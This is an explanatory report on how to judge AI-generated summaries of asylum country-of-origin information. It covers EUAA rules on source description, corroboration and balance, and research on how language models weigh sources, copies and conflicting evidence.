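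The judges also vary the weight they give to a single organisation. In an earlier case they had given due weight to UNHCR's assessment of one applicant's claim, but in another they gave less weight to its concerns about general humanitarian conditions, because such conditions do not necessarily show that a particular person risks ill-treatment. The British government argued in *NA.* that UNHCR's paper on Sri Lanka did not use the court's high threshold for ill-treatment. The judges nevertheless agreed with a British tribunal that the paper deserved "substantive weight".

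### Anonymous sources and social media

In *Sufi and Elmi*, the British government relied on a report by officials who had gone to Nairobi because the Foreign Office advised against travel to Somalia. The report identified most interviewees only as "an international NGO", "a diplomatic source" or "a security advisor". The government explained that these interviewees had asked for anonymity to protect their staff and operations, and that a Norwegian report on Somalia also used anonymous sources.

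The judges accepted that sources may have good reasons to stay anonymous. But few international NGOs or diplomatic missions had any presence in southern and central Somalia, so labelling a source as one of these did not show whether it knew the area. The judges therefore gave no substantial weight to the sources' information where it was unsupported or contradictory. This weakened the government's argument, based on the report, that Mogadishu still had a fair degree of normality. The judges did use the report where it fitted other evidence, for example citing one source's account of random attacks on civilians alongside a similar point from the Norwegian report.

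The EUAA tells drafters to describe anonymous sources as fully as they safely can, including their role, experience, methods and presence in the area. "A manager at a medical charity with staff in Mogadishu" keeps the source anonymous but is much more useful than "an international NGO". A model summarizing a report has only the details the report gives, and it may drop some of them. An assessor can check for this by comparing the summary's description of each anonymous source with the original.

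Social media posts can also be useful, since the person posting may be an eyewitness. The EUAA allows them but calls for particular care in identifying the person behind the account and cross-checking the content, because posts often get no editorial review. It suggests looking for the tick that marks a verified account on Facebook or Twitter, but this advice dates from 2019. Twitter, now X, began selling its blue tick in 2022, so that tick is no longer good evidence of who is posting.

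### One source, two levels of reliability

The insurgent group in the EUAA's Example 5 reports clashes truthfully but skews the casualty figures in its own favour. Suppose that researchers managed to check 100 of its claims, with these results:

| Subject of the claim | Claims checked | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| A clash took place | 80 | 76 | 95% |
| Number of casualties | 20 | 2 | 10% |
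| All claims | 100 | 78 | 78% |

A single credibility score of 78% is wrong for both the group's reports of clashes and its casualty figures. If a summarising tool accepts sources that score above 70%, it will repeat the false casualty figures. If it requires 80%, it will reject dependable reports of clashes, which may be the only ones from a remote district. No threshold would let the tool accept one kind of claim and reject the other. The group could also raise its score without becoming more honest, by announcing more clashes and fewer casualty figures.

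Scoring a source separately on each subject solves this problem. It also fits EASO's guidance, which allows an assessment to find a source unreliable on specific topics only. But separate scores need more data than researchers usually have. If 2 of the group's 20 checked claims about casualties are correct, its true accuracy on casualties could plausibly be anywhere from about 1% to 32%, and in a war it may be impossible to check even 20 claims. Someone also has to decide how finely to divide the topics.

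A written reason is often better than a number because it can show the direction of the error. Suppose the group announces that it attacked an army post, killed 60 soldiers and lost two men. If it follows its usual pattern, the army lost fewer than 60 soldiers and the group lost at least two men. A reader who saw only a score of 10% would ignore both figures. The group's record on clashes also has limits, because it may report truthfully on the clashes it mentions and leave out the ones it lost.

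For this attack, the warning the EUAA requires could read: "The insurgents reported attacking the post and killing 60 soldiers, but they regularly exaggerate the army's losses."

Anyone can alter an article on Wikipedia (the EUAA's Example 4), and it is often unclear who wrote it, what they know about the subject and why they added the information. A score for each topic is less helpful here because two articles on the same topic may have quite different authors. It is usually best to open and assess the source that the article cites, then cite that source instead.

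### Which sources models favour

Early research tested what made a text convincing to a model, without giving the model the text's source. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, collected web pages that gave opposite answers to disputed questions, such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They gave models two conflicting passages at a time and recorded which one the answer agreed with. Adding scientific references or a more objective tone did not help a passage and sometimes hurt it. Adding a sentence saying that the passage was about the question made answers agree with it substantially more often.

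These results are dated, since the models included Llama 2 and GPT-4. The passages also came without web addresses or publication dates, so the models had little way to tell who had written them or when. The experiment is still a reason to be wary of tools that strip these details from documents.

Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested the effect of the source directly. They created 7,440 pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and organisations, such as two birth dates for the same person. Thirteen open-weight models (models that anyone can download) had to choose between the two versions, first without sources and then with an invented source attached to each. The effect of the sources is:

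source preference = P(A | with sources) − P(A | without sources)

Here P(A) is the probability the model gives to version A. Suppose a model gives version A 50% when no sources are named, and 65% when A is attributed to a government agency and B to a social media user. Its preference for the agency is then 15 percentage points. Schuster and colleagues presented each pair in both orders because models tend to favour an answer based on its position.

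Taken together, the models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to private individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both kinds of institution above both kinds of individual. All 13 also tended to favour newspapers with higher circulation and accounts with more followers. COI researchers reject this kind of hierarchy, and the preference for popular sources could lead a model to discount a small local group that knows the most about an incident.

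The preference for governments is more sensible than it looks, because the government sources were agencies suited to the facts in question. For facts about people, for example, the source might be a civil registry, which is a good authority on birth dates. A COI researcher would also trust a registry on birth dates, but would not trust a ministry's denial that its police had killed protesters. The experiment does not show whether the models would make this distinction. Schuster and colleagues acknowledge that credibility depends on the topic, and cite an early experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

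An evaluator could use the same formula to test whether a model makes this distinction. The test would need some facts on which the government is a good authority, such as the date a law took effect, and some it has a motive to lie about, such as the number of protesters its police killed. A model that follows the COI rules should prefer the government source for the date but not for the number of deaths. *From Evidence to Belief* (2025) describes another test that varies the source's credibility, using an anonymous online post or an individual as the less credible source.

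Asking a model to rate its sources is a poor substitute for such a test. Schuster and colleagues also asked models which of two sources was more credible, and in 38 of 195 comparisons the answer contradicted the preference shown in the model's earlier choices. Wan and colleagues had already found little connection between how convincing a model rated a passage and how often the model's answer agreed with it.

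Instructions have limited effect as well. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) reports that a source's identity can completely override the content, and that simple prompts are often not enough to prevent this. The models' source preferences varied with the model, the task and how the source was presented. Telling a model to consider credibility may even strengthen its tendency to rank sources by type. When Schuster and colleagues did this while testing whether repeating a claim makes models believe it, the models moved further towards the government source.

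These experiments isolate one choice, but a search tool also decides which pages to open and cite. Schuster and colleagues report that Dai and colleagues (2025) found that political bias strongly influences which news articles models cite. The models in *Whose Facts Win?* had to pick an answer without reasoning step by step, and they were much weaker than the best models of late 2026, which may assess sources better. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) examines how agents favour items by source and how to reduce this.

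### Two requirements

To meet the requirement for range, a summary must use every kind of source that had relevant information on each topic central to the question, or explain why it left one out. The kinds of source are governments, international organisations, NGOs, the media, and academics or other experts. A kind does not count as missing if its only relevant source is dubious on that topic, because the EUAA allows drafters to leave such sources out.

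Suppose a model searches for casualty figures and finds a UN report, a ministry statement, two NGO reports and a newspaper investigation. If it cites only the NGO reports, it has used one of the four kinds available, so it fails unless it explains the omissions. It would pass if it had searched for the other three kinds and found none.

An assessor needs the search record to apply this requirement, because the summary alone cannot show whether the model searched for a ministry statement and found none, found one and left it out, or never searched for one. The summary should fail if the record shows that the model never searched for a missing kind of source. Bibliographies in Home Office notes are a partial record, since they list the sources that drafters consulted as well as those they cited, but not the searches. If the model works from a fixed set of documents, the assessor can use that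 set instead of a search record.

Counting kinds of source is a crude way to measure range. A state newspaper and an exile newspaper are both media but may have opposite views, and an NGO and a newspaper may have interviewed the same witness. If the set of documents is fixed, the evaluator can also list the viewpoints in advance and check whether the summary covers them.

The requirement for description has three parts:

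1. The summary introduces each little-known source at first mention, with its expertise or its connection to the events.
2. It keeps whatever the original report reveals about an anonymous source's role and presence in the area.
3. Wherever it uses a source on a topic for which that source is dubious, it gives a warning and the reason.

A warning about a source's reliability has to be next to the claim it applies to. A general note that some sources may be biased would fail, because the reader could not tell which figure to doubt. "According to the insurgents, 60 soldiers died" would also fail, because it identifies the source without mentioning that the insurgents habitually exaggerate.

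An assessor can check this requirement without the search record, using the summary, its sources and the list of dubious sources by topic. The assessor also has to verify the descriptions, since a model could invent an organisation's expertise, and must decide in advance which sources count as well known. The EUAA usually leaves the United Nations, Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International undescribed because its readers know them. A summary for the general public should describe more of its sources than a report for asylum officials.

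## Corroboration: counting independent sources

A summary can cite every kind of source and still rest on a single account, because governments, newspapers and NGOs repeat one another. COI researchers therefore find out where each source got its information before they treat agreement as evidence. The EUAA uses four terms for this part of the work:

- Cross-checking: comparing different and unrelated sources to see whether they report the same thing.
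- Corroboration: finding matching accounts that are independent of one another. Cross-checking may produce corroboration, or it may turn up a contradiction.
- False corroboration: apparent agreement between sources that all drew on the same original.
- Round-tripping: secondary sources citing one another in place of the original.

In the EUAA's Example 2, a 2005 government report uses a 2004 human-rights report, and a newspaper quotes the government report in 2006. A COI researcher who cites only the newspaper has missed the round-tripping, and readers will mistake a two-year-old finding for a new one. If the researcher also cites the 2004 and 2005 reports to back up the newspaper, the result is false corroboration, because all three references lead back to one investigation. Citing the 2004 report alone, with its date, avoids both errors.

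False corroboration can also happen without round-tripping. Suppose two newspapers print the same Reuters story on the same morning. The information is current and neither newspaper cites the other, but a researcher who uses both to confirm an incident still has only one account of it. Checking that each cited document supports the claim catches neither error, because every document contains the claim.

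### What a copy is worth

Bayes' rule shows how much a reader loses by mistaking copies for independent reports. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

odds after a report = odds before it × P(report | claim true) / P(report | claim false)

Suppose a caseworker starts with a 20% probability (odds of 0.25) that soldiers burned a village, and each source is three times as likely to report the burning if it happened as if it did not. Each independent report then multiplies the odds by 3.

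| Evidence | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No reports | 0.25 | 20% |
| One report | 0.75 | 43% |
| Two independent reports | 2.25 | 69% |
| Three independent reports | 6.75 | 87% |
| One report and two copies of it | 0.75 | 43% |

The copies add no evidence because a website that reprints everything from a news agency would carry the agency's story whether or not it was true. Once the caseworker has the agency's report, a reprint therefore multiplies the odds by 1, leaving them unchanged. A caseworker who mistook the copies for separate reports would be 87% sure when the evidence justifies only 43%.

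Many sources are neither independent nor exact copies. A newspaper may reprint the agency's story but also telephone the local hospital. For sources whose errors follow a normal distribution with the same variance and a correlation of ρ, *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives the number of independent sources that *k* dependent ones are worth:

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

With a correlation of 0.5, three sources count as 1.5 independent ones, and adding more sources never brings the total above two. For the burned village, this would give a probability of about 57%. Researchers cannot measure this correlation for most reports of an atrocity, but the formula shows that counting each origin only once can discard some evidence, such as the newspaper's call to the hospital, though this is usually a smaller mistake than counting every copy in full.

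People make the larger mistake too. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) calls it correlation neglect and cites several empirical studies of it. A caseworker who reads only that "several sources" reported the burning cannot correct for it, because the summary omits where those sources got their information.

### When one source is not enough

COI researchers do not have to corroborate everything. The EUAA considers the need especially strong in four cases:

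- The information concerns a core matter in an asylum claim or a core research question.
- It describes a major trend or a significant situation.
- It falls short of some of the quality standards.
- It comes from anonymous sources.

Researchers have less need, or none, to cross-check obvious facts or incidents that illustrate a trend described by more general sources. Example 3 concerns an insurgent attack on a village in the summer of 2017. Researchers have a strong need to cross-check the attack if it is central to someone's claim, but less need or none if it is one entry in a chronology of insurgent attacks that year.

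Whether a sentence needs corroboration therefore depends on the question the summary answers, so an evaluator should mark the core facts for each question before any model answers it. The exemption for illustrations does not extend to a trend they show together. If every incident in a chronology comes from one database, the trend rests on that database and still needs corroboration.

Researchers who find only one source for information that needs corroboration may still use the information, but the EUAA requires them to state that they found only one source, describe it briefly and explain the context. That context includes how widely others report on the country or subject, whether the press is free, whether censorship or self-censorship occurs, and whether the source was uniquely placed to document the matter.

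This context helps the reader interpret the absence of other reports. If dozens of journalists work in a capital and only one reports a massacre in its main square, the others' silence is a reason for doubt. In a closed district with a single monitoring group, nobody else would have reported a massacre even if it happened, so the lack of other reports means little. An acceptable notice might read: "Only the Northern Monitoring Group reported the killings. It has staff in the district, which the authorities have closed to journalists."

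The rule should also apply when a model finds ten documents that all repeat one report, because otherwise a summary could omit the notice by citing the copies.

### Tracing a claim to its origins

An assessor can check for false corroboration in four steps:

1. For each cited document, find out where it got this particular claim.
2. Draw an arrow from the document to that source, and continue until the trail reaches whoever witnessed or first documented the matter.
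3. Count the distinct end points. These are the origins.
4. Compare the count with the number of sources that the summary claims or implies.

Suppose a summary states that "several sources report that soldiers killed 12 people at the market" and cites five documents.

| Document | Where it got the death toll | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Human-rights report | Its own interviews with two survivors | Human-rights group |
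| UN briefing | The human-rights report | Human-rights group |
| First newspaper | A news agency whose reporter visited the hospital | News agency |
| Second newspaper | The same agency story | News agency |
| News website | Not stated | Unknown |

The five documents have two known origins. The website may have sent its own reporter or copied one of the others, so the true number is two or three. In general, if an assessor finds *k* known origins and *u* documents of unknown origin, the number of origins lies between *k* and *k* + *u*, or between 1 and *u* if *k* is zero. The assessor should use the lower figure when grading, because a summary should not get credit for independence that nobody has established.

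The sentence about the market passes the EUAA's checklist question about "several" and "many" if the reviewer counts its five footnotes, but fails if the reviewer counts origins and "several" requires at least three. The EUAA sets no minimum for either word, so the evaluator has to choose one and publish it. The writer can avoid the problem by naming the origins: "A human-rights group and a news agency separately reported 12 deaths. A news website gave the same figure without naming its source."

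The assessor has to trace each claim, not just the document it appears in. If the UN briefing took the death toll from the human-rights group but used its own satellite images to show that the market had burned, it would be an independent origin for the fire but not for the deaths. Where possible, the assessor should also trace claims back to individual witnesses. If the agency's reporter got the death toll from the same two survivors as the human-rights group, the agency and the group would be two original sources relying on one set of witnesses, so their agreement would be false corroboration.

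A summary therefore passes if, for each statement that needs corroboration, it claims or implies no more independent sources than the assessor can trace. If the assessor can trace only one, the summary must include the single-source notice. A long row of footnotes can imply wide agreement even without the word "several", so the text or footnotes should show which documents repeat others.

### Copies that give no credit

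The first step is easy when a newspaper prints "Reuters" above the story, but many copies carry no such credit. For *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026) searched 200,000 English-language news articles from 2017 to 2019 for copies. Their software linked 18.9% of the articles to a near-identical text at another outlet. The true share is higher because the sample covered only about 28% of the collection and so left out many matching articles.

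They also classified 150 of the linked pairs. In 52 pairs both outlets carried the same agency story, in 40 they had the same owner, in 22 one had licensed material from elsewhere, in 8 both reproduced the same press release, and in 1 a site had republished another outlet's article. The other 27 were false alarms caused by shared text such as login notices. A bibliography with five newspapers may therefore contain much less reporting than it seems to.

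Text matching identifies reprints only when the original wording survives. The software recognised 92% of reprints after the researchers had removed the agency's credit, the first line and the last 30% of the text. When three language models rewrote 200 articles, it recognised none of the rewrites. AI rewriting can thus make one story look like many separate ones.

Metales and colleagues had more success comparing details such as names, dates and numbers. Someone who reports independently on an event usually adds details, such as another witness, while a rewrite mostly repeats the existing ones. This test detected 81% to 91% of the plain AI rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. But it detected only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on the same source, because journalists add details of their own. COI researchers would most need help with these articles,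 but for now someone has to read them.

Shared mistakes are another clue that sources are not independent. A question of fact usually has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so independent sources will often agree when they are right but seldom make the same error. Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2009), in *Integrating Conflicting Data*, developed a way to detect copying between databases. A companion paper, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues' *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, mentions two false stories that had recently spread online, a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a "second bankruptcy" of United Airlines.

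In Dong and colleagues' example, five sources list the employers of five researchers. One source is right about all five, and a second is right about some. The third makes several mistakes, and the last two copy from it. A majority vote gives the wrong employer for three researchers, because each copied error gets three votes and the correct answer gets at most two. Ignoring the two copiers corrects two of these answers and leaves the third tied. Giving more weight to the most accurate source breaks the tie.

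Their formula for the probability of copying also uses Bayes' rule. Suppose that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has ten possible wrong answers, and that a copier takes 80% of its answers from the other source. Each item on which two sources agree or differ then changes the odds that one copied from the other:

| What the two sources have | Effect on the odds of copying |
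|---|---|
| The same correct answer | Multiplied by 1.2 |
| The same wrong answer | Multiplied by about 40 |
| Different answers | Multiplied by 0.2 |

If the starting probability of copying is 20%, five shared correct answers raise it only to 38%, while three shared correct answers and two shared errors raise it above 99%. In COI work, two reports may give the same death toll because both are right. If they also place the village in the same wrong district and misspell the commander's name in the same way, one probably copied from the other, or both copied from a third.

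Dong and colleagues acknowledge that shared errors alone do not show which source copied the other. A copier may also verify some of what it copies or add information of its own, so the method reduces the weight of its vote instead of ignoring it. With the 80% assumed above, a source that copies from one other counts as 0.2 of a vote. The method also needs many facts per source and some idea of which are true, whereas a COI researcher may have two short articles about one disputed incident. In that case, a shared error is a reason to investigate possible copying but does not prove it.

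### What language models count

Tests of language models mostly vary how many documents support an answer, and only a few vary where those documents came from. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduced RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions whose documents disagree. Some disagreements are legitimate, as when a question about Michael Jordan's year of birth has one answer for the basketball player and another for a professor of the same name. Each question has one to three valid answers, each supported by one to three documents, and may also come with false or irrelevant documents. A response passes only if it contains every valid answer and no false one. Llama 3.3 70B passed 33% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 25% when given all of a question's documents in one prompt.

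In a separate test, Wang and colleagues used questions with two valid answers. They kept one document supporting the first answer and increased the number supporting the second from one to three. Llama's score fell by up to 8%, which they attribute to the model's tendency to favour the answer with more documents. In another test, adding as many as three documents with a false answer reduced its score by 46%.

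Their remedy, MADAM-RAG, assigns each document to a separate instance of the model. The instances debate for up to three rounds, and another combines their answers. This makes it harder for a popular answer to crowd out one that appears in a single document. MADAM-RAG raised scores on RAMDocs, but only to 34% for Llama and 28% for GPT-4o-mini. It also has no way to discount copies, so three reprints of a story would get three instances in the debate. RAMDocs cannot test for this, because it records what each document supports but not where the document got it.

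Schuster and colleagues tested repeated text separately from additional sources, and found that models responded to how often a version of a fact appeared rather than how many sources gave it. Their 13 models generally preferred a government agency's version to a social media user's. All of them switched to the social media version when it appeared in two separate tables, whether the tables came from two different users or the same one. But when a single table named two users as its sources, the models kept to the government's version.

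Asking the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough. Extra training worked better. For one small model, training combined with an instruction to consider credibility reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%.

Rewording can make repetition more persuasive to a model. Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, gave four models documents that contradicted their initial answers to controversial yes-or-no questions. Paraphrases of a single document changed 70% to 77% of the answers, compared with 63% to 68% for distinct documents. However, when distinct documents did change an answer, fewer were needed. Paraphrases also had less effect when the model already had a document on each side, which is a practical reason to retrieve opposing evidence.

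Metales and colleagues tested whether telling a model about the copying helps. They showed four models false claims about invented people, accompanied by one news report, three identical reports from different outlets, or the same three reports and a note that all were reprints of one agency story. The table gives the share of 80 false claims that each model accepted.

| Model | One report | Three copies | Three copies and the note |
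|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that counted origins would have about the same figure in all three columns. Llama and phi4 treated copies as confirmation, and the note changed their answers little. For the two Gemini models, the rise from one report to three copies was not statistically significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro overreacted to the note, rejecting every claim, including true ones, although it had accepted most claims based on a single report. A summary that discarded a well-documented killing because newspapers had reprinted the story would be as wrong as one that counted each reprint as a separate source.

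Removing copies before giving the reports to the model worked better. In a test with claims inserted into real articles, giving phi4 only one report from each group of copies reduced the share of false claims it accepted from around 60% to 9%. The figure was 14% when AI had rewritten the copies, and 34% when the rewrites also contained invented details. Filtering also reduced the share of true claims it accepted by 2.4 percentage points. No such filter can detect sources that agree on a false story in advance without copying each other, as two ministries might.

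Repetition does less harm when nothing is in dispute. In *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness*, Ross, van der Vegt and colleagues (2026) asked four small models about fictional events on which the documents did not conflict. Five copies of a document hardly changed the results. For Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy was 73% with one document, 72% with five copies and 88% with five different documents. The different documents helped the model find the answer, but they did not corroborate one another, because they differed in genre and did not come from separate investigations.

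### A benchmark for independence

*LaunderBench* (Jiao, Liao and Sun, 2026) scores independence directly. It gives a model five pages about an invented fact, such as a town's founding date, so that the model cannot answer from memory. In 100 scenarios, every page traces back to one weak origin, such as an anonymous forum post whose writer admits to guessing. In 96 matching scenarios, at least two independent primary records support the claim. If a model presents the weakly sourced claim as established, the benchmark counts this as an error called citation laundering.

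Seven of the 12 models did this in 29% to 96% of the scenarios. Among the six worst, 79% of the answers that treated a claim as established cited agreement between multiple sources, which is the mistake the check on "several" is meant to catch. GPT-5.5, o3 and three Claude models made the error at most 5% of the time and still accepted 79% to 100% of the well-supported claims.

A model might have a low error rate from detecting that the forum post was a guess, without detecting the shared origin. Jiao and colleagues therefore wrote 100 pairs of page sets in the same neutral style. The two sets in each pair differed only in two citations, which determined whether the pages went back to one origin or two. The table shows how often some of the models presented the claim as established.

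| Model | One shared origin | Two independent origins |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4% | 93% |
| o3 | 12% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 50% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53% | 62% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68% | 75% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 98% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 100% |

Of the 12 models, only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the number of origins. Some others could trace the origins but did not use the result. When asked to identify the origins, Gemini 2.5 Flash did so correctly in 84 of the 100 shared-origin sets, yet it presented the claim as established in 98.

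*What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), which also examines how models respond to whether evidence is independent, warns that sensitivity to independence does not measure factual correctness. Two independent witnesses can both be mistaken, so a model that counts independent sources correctly still has to assess their reliability.

Research tools in which one model reads the documents and another writes the summary can lose track of how many independent sources support a claim. GPT-4o recognised weak or circular sourcing in 97 of the 100 original scenarios when asked directly, but it presented 76 of the claims as established when it had to answer from its own notes without the pages. Attaching its earlier verdict to the notes reduced this to 3. Adding more models does not supply the missing corroboration, because agents that share a document collection or a tool may provide much less independent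 information than their number suggests, as *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) points out.

A COI tool should therefore store the known origins with each claim, and the model writing the summary should take its wording from that record. Jiao and colleagues tested such records only on single claims, not whole reports, and their invented pages always showed who had cited whom. When real documents leave out these links, someone has to infer them from quotations, publication dates and similar wording, any of which can mislead. The record should then give a range, such as "two or three origins", and list the documents whose origin is unknown.

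## Balance: presenting evidence that conflicts

Tracing claims to their origins shows how many independent accounts support each side of a dispute, but the writer still has to decide how to present the sides. The EUAA's definition of balance requires proportionate weight as well as varied sources. A writer can consult varied sources and still give a worthless account as much weight as a careful one.

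The EUAA does not explain what makes weight proportional. It comes closest in its rules on COI conclusions, which require drafters to consider how important each factor is relative to the whole. For conflicting evidence, this means each account should get as much weight as the evidence behind it justifies.

Balance is easy to confuse with four other things. Suppose a ministry reports that an air strike killed 10 people, but the hospital that received the bodies lists 60 names.

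- Equal space: a paragraph for each figure would suggest that the two are equally well supported.
- Neutral tone: the EUAA defines neutrality separately, as not taking sides or favouring an outcome. A summary that gave only the ministry's figure could have a perfectly neutral tone.
- Averaging: "about 35 deaths" is a figure that nobody reported.
- Refusing to judge: "the death toll is disputed" is true, but it keeps the list of names from the reader.

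A balanced version would be: "The hospital that received the bodies listed 60 dead by name. The ministry reported 10 deaths and did not explain how it had counted them."

*The Table of Media Bias Elements* (2026), a classification of bias in journalism, defines false balance as presenting opposing views as equally credible when the evidence clearly favours one. It traces the habit to a fair-minded wish to let audiences form their own opinions, and argues that this suits matters of opinion but not verifiable facts. Many disputes in COI fall between the two. The number of people who died in the air strike is a fact, but nobody outside the country may be able to verify it. Besides false balance, a drafter therefore risks the opposite error of treating an open question as settled.

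### The rule on contradictions

The EUAA requires researchers to present relevant conflicting information together and to assess the sources explicitly, so that readers can decide how much weight to give each account. Few people read a COI report from beginning to end, so if the ministry's figure were in one chapter and the hospital's in another, a caseworker might see only one of them.

The rule leaves readers to weigh the conflicting evidence, but the drafter cannot avoid influencing how they do so. An account looks stronger if the drafter puts it first, gives it more detail or writes "found" instead of "claimed". If the drafter assesses the evidence explicitly, readers can see the drafter's reasons and disagree with them.

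None of the 22 questions on the EUAA's checklist for reviewers is about contradictions. The closest ones are about source variety and neutral language, and a report could pass both even if it left out one side of its central dispute.

Some AI systems are designed to do the opposite of what the rule requires. *ConflictRAG* (2026) describes a method that uses entailment software to detect contradictory passages and then answers from the passages that agree. This may be sensible for a quiz question when one web page has a typo, but for the air strike it could hide that a second figure exists.

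Accounts can differ without contradicting each other. Two death tolls can both be right if one dates from Tuesday and the other from Friday, or if only one includes fighters. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) describe a search for when Toyota "first" came, which returned 1933, 1937 and 1955, among other dates. The full articles showed that the dates belonged to different events in the company's history. Before reporting a contradiction, a writer should check that the accounts concern the same event, place and period and use the same definitions.

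### Nine weak sources against one strong one

Suppose people find 40 bodies in a grave outside a town. Nine local websites report that rebels killed them, but none names a witness. A forensic team that examined the bodies concludes that soldiers did it.

The odds formula used earlier for corroboration shows why the count of nine to one does not settle who was responsible. We start with even odds between rebels and soldiers, and assume that the forensic team is ten times as likely to reach its conclusion if soldiers did it as if rebels did. The result then depends on how much each website's report shifts the odds.

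| What the nine reports are worth | Probability that rebels did it |
|---|---|
| Independent, each 1.2 times as likely if rebels did it | 34% |
| Independent, each 1.5 times as likely if rebels did it | 79% |
| Nine copies of one report that is 1.5 times as likely if rebels did it | 13% |

A website has a ratio of 1.2 if it would blame rebels 60% of the time when they were guilty and 50% of the time when they were not. If the second figure is 40%, the ratio is 1.5. No researcher can measure these rates that precisely for a local website, yet the difference reverses the conclusion. Someone has to judge how well informed the websites are, and that judgement determines what a proportionate summary looks like. Enough independent weak sources can also outweigh a strong one.

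Metrics that count documents avoid this judgement by treating every document as equal. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026), in *ConflictScore*, split an answer into single claims and have a model label each supplied document as supporting a claim, contradicting it or irrelevant to it. One of their two scores is the average, over all claims, of this ratio:

contradicting documents / (supporting documents + contradicting documents)

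Lower scores are better. The claim that rebels killed the 40 people scores 0.1, because nine documents support it and one contradicts it. The claim that soldiers killed them scores 0.9. A summary that gave the websites' account would therefore score much better than one that gave the forensic team's.

Liu and colleagues designed the score to reward answers that acknowledge both sides, so a document counts as support if it supports any part of a claim. "Nine websites blame rebels, but a forensic team that examined the bodies blames soldiers" could score a perfect 0. "Some sources blame rebels and others blame soldiers" could also score 0, even though it leaves out what the reader needs to weigh the sources. If the software split the first sentence in two and scored each half as a claim about who was responsible, the average would be 0.5, a worse score than a sentence that simply accused the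 rebels would get. Liu and colleagues suspect that such splitting worsened the scores of models they had instructed to attribute information to its sources, as COI rules require.

They acknowledge that treating all sources equally is a limitation, and one of their examples shows why. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After receiving feedback about conflicts in the documents, it changed its answer because several apparently authoritative pages stated that chewing was illegal.

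Asking models for balance had little effect. Liu and colleagues gave three models conflicting documents on 100 topics and asked for short reports. With a plain prompt, 51% of the claims in GPT-5.4 Mini's reports had documents on both sides. Detailed instructions to hedge, attribute information and note conflicts lowered that share only to 50%, and for Qwen3 the share rose from 54% to 56%. Because of the splitting problem, the reports may have improved more than the scores did.

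A prompt can also include a bad instruction. The prompt in *Factual Yet One-Sided* (2026) includes a sensible instruction not to accept a conclusion just because a document is longer or more strongly worded, but it also includes one to weigh the strongest evidence from both sides equally. In the case of the grave, following that second instruction would mean giving the best of nine unsourced reports the same weight as a forensic examination.

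### A denial of a well-documented attack

Suppose UN investigators conclude that a country's air force bombed a hospital. They visited the site, identified fragments of a bomb that only the air force uses, and interviewed 14 survivors separately. The ministry of defence denies the attack and publishes nothing to support its denial.

"The UN says that the air force bombed the hospital, and the ministry says that it did not" is false balance, even though it attributes both accounts correctly and gives them about the same length. A reader would think that two official bodies disagreed and that there was no reason to believe one over the other. A better version is: "UN investigators who visited the site concluded that the air force had bombed the hospital, based on bomb fragments and interviews with 14 survivors. The ministry of defence denied this but published no evidence."

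There is a case for leaving the denial out, since drafters may omit dubious sources. *The Table of Media Bias Elements* also cites Barrera and colleagues (2020) to support the claim that false statements can sway an audience even when a fact-check accompanies them.

A government's denial of an attack can be good evidence about the government even if it is poor evidence about the attack. The ministry's denial of the bombing may matter to an asylum claim, because a state that does not admit an attack is unlikely to prosecute those responsible. The denial may also include a claim that investigators can check, such as that all aircraft were grounded that day. A short, attributed mention next to the stronger evidence gives the reader this information without presenting the denial as a serious competing account.

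The right weight for each account would change if the investigators could not enter the area and relied on two anonymous callers, while the ministry published complete flight records. There would still be one accusation and one denial. A judge would have to consider access, methods and motives together, and there is no agreed way to weigh a bomb fragment against the word of anonymous callers.

### Whether summaries include differing accounts

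Early researchers tested whether a summary mentions the different accounts at all, which is simpler than testing whether it represents them in proportion. In *Embrace Divergence for Richer Insights*, Huang, Laban and colleagues (2023) built the DiverseSumm benchmark from 245 news stories with ten articles each. They used GPT-3.5 to write questions that the articles answered differently, grouped the answers by meaning, and had people validate them. On average, a story has about 2.5 questions and a question has about 3.4 groups of answers.

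Human annotators found that the articles supported 96% of the sentences in GPT-4's summaries, but the summaries covered only 37% of the differing answers. A version of GPT-3.5 that could read all ten articles at once did about the same, with 98% and 36%. These summaries would have scored nearly perfectly on a grounding check, even though they left out almost two-thirds of the differing answers.

These models are now very old, so the percentages are mainly of historical interest, but two patterns are still worth testing for. Models were more likely to include an answer when more articles contained it, so a finding that appears in only one forensic report is more likely to be left out. The more faithful models also drew more on the first and last articles in the prompt than on those in the middle. An evaluator can test for this by reordering the documents and rerunning the model.

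High coverage would not make a summary balanced, because coverage counts every answer equally. Many of the differing answers also do not conflict. For example, on the question of why some people wanted to slow down AI development, some articles mentioned misuse by bad actors and others mentioned the need for regulation, and both can be true.

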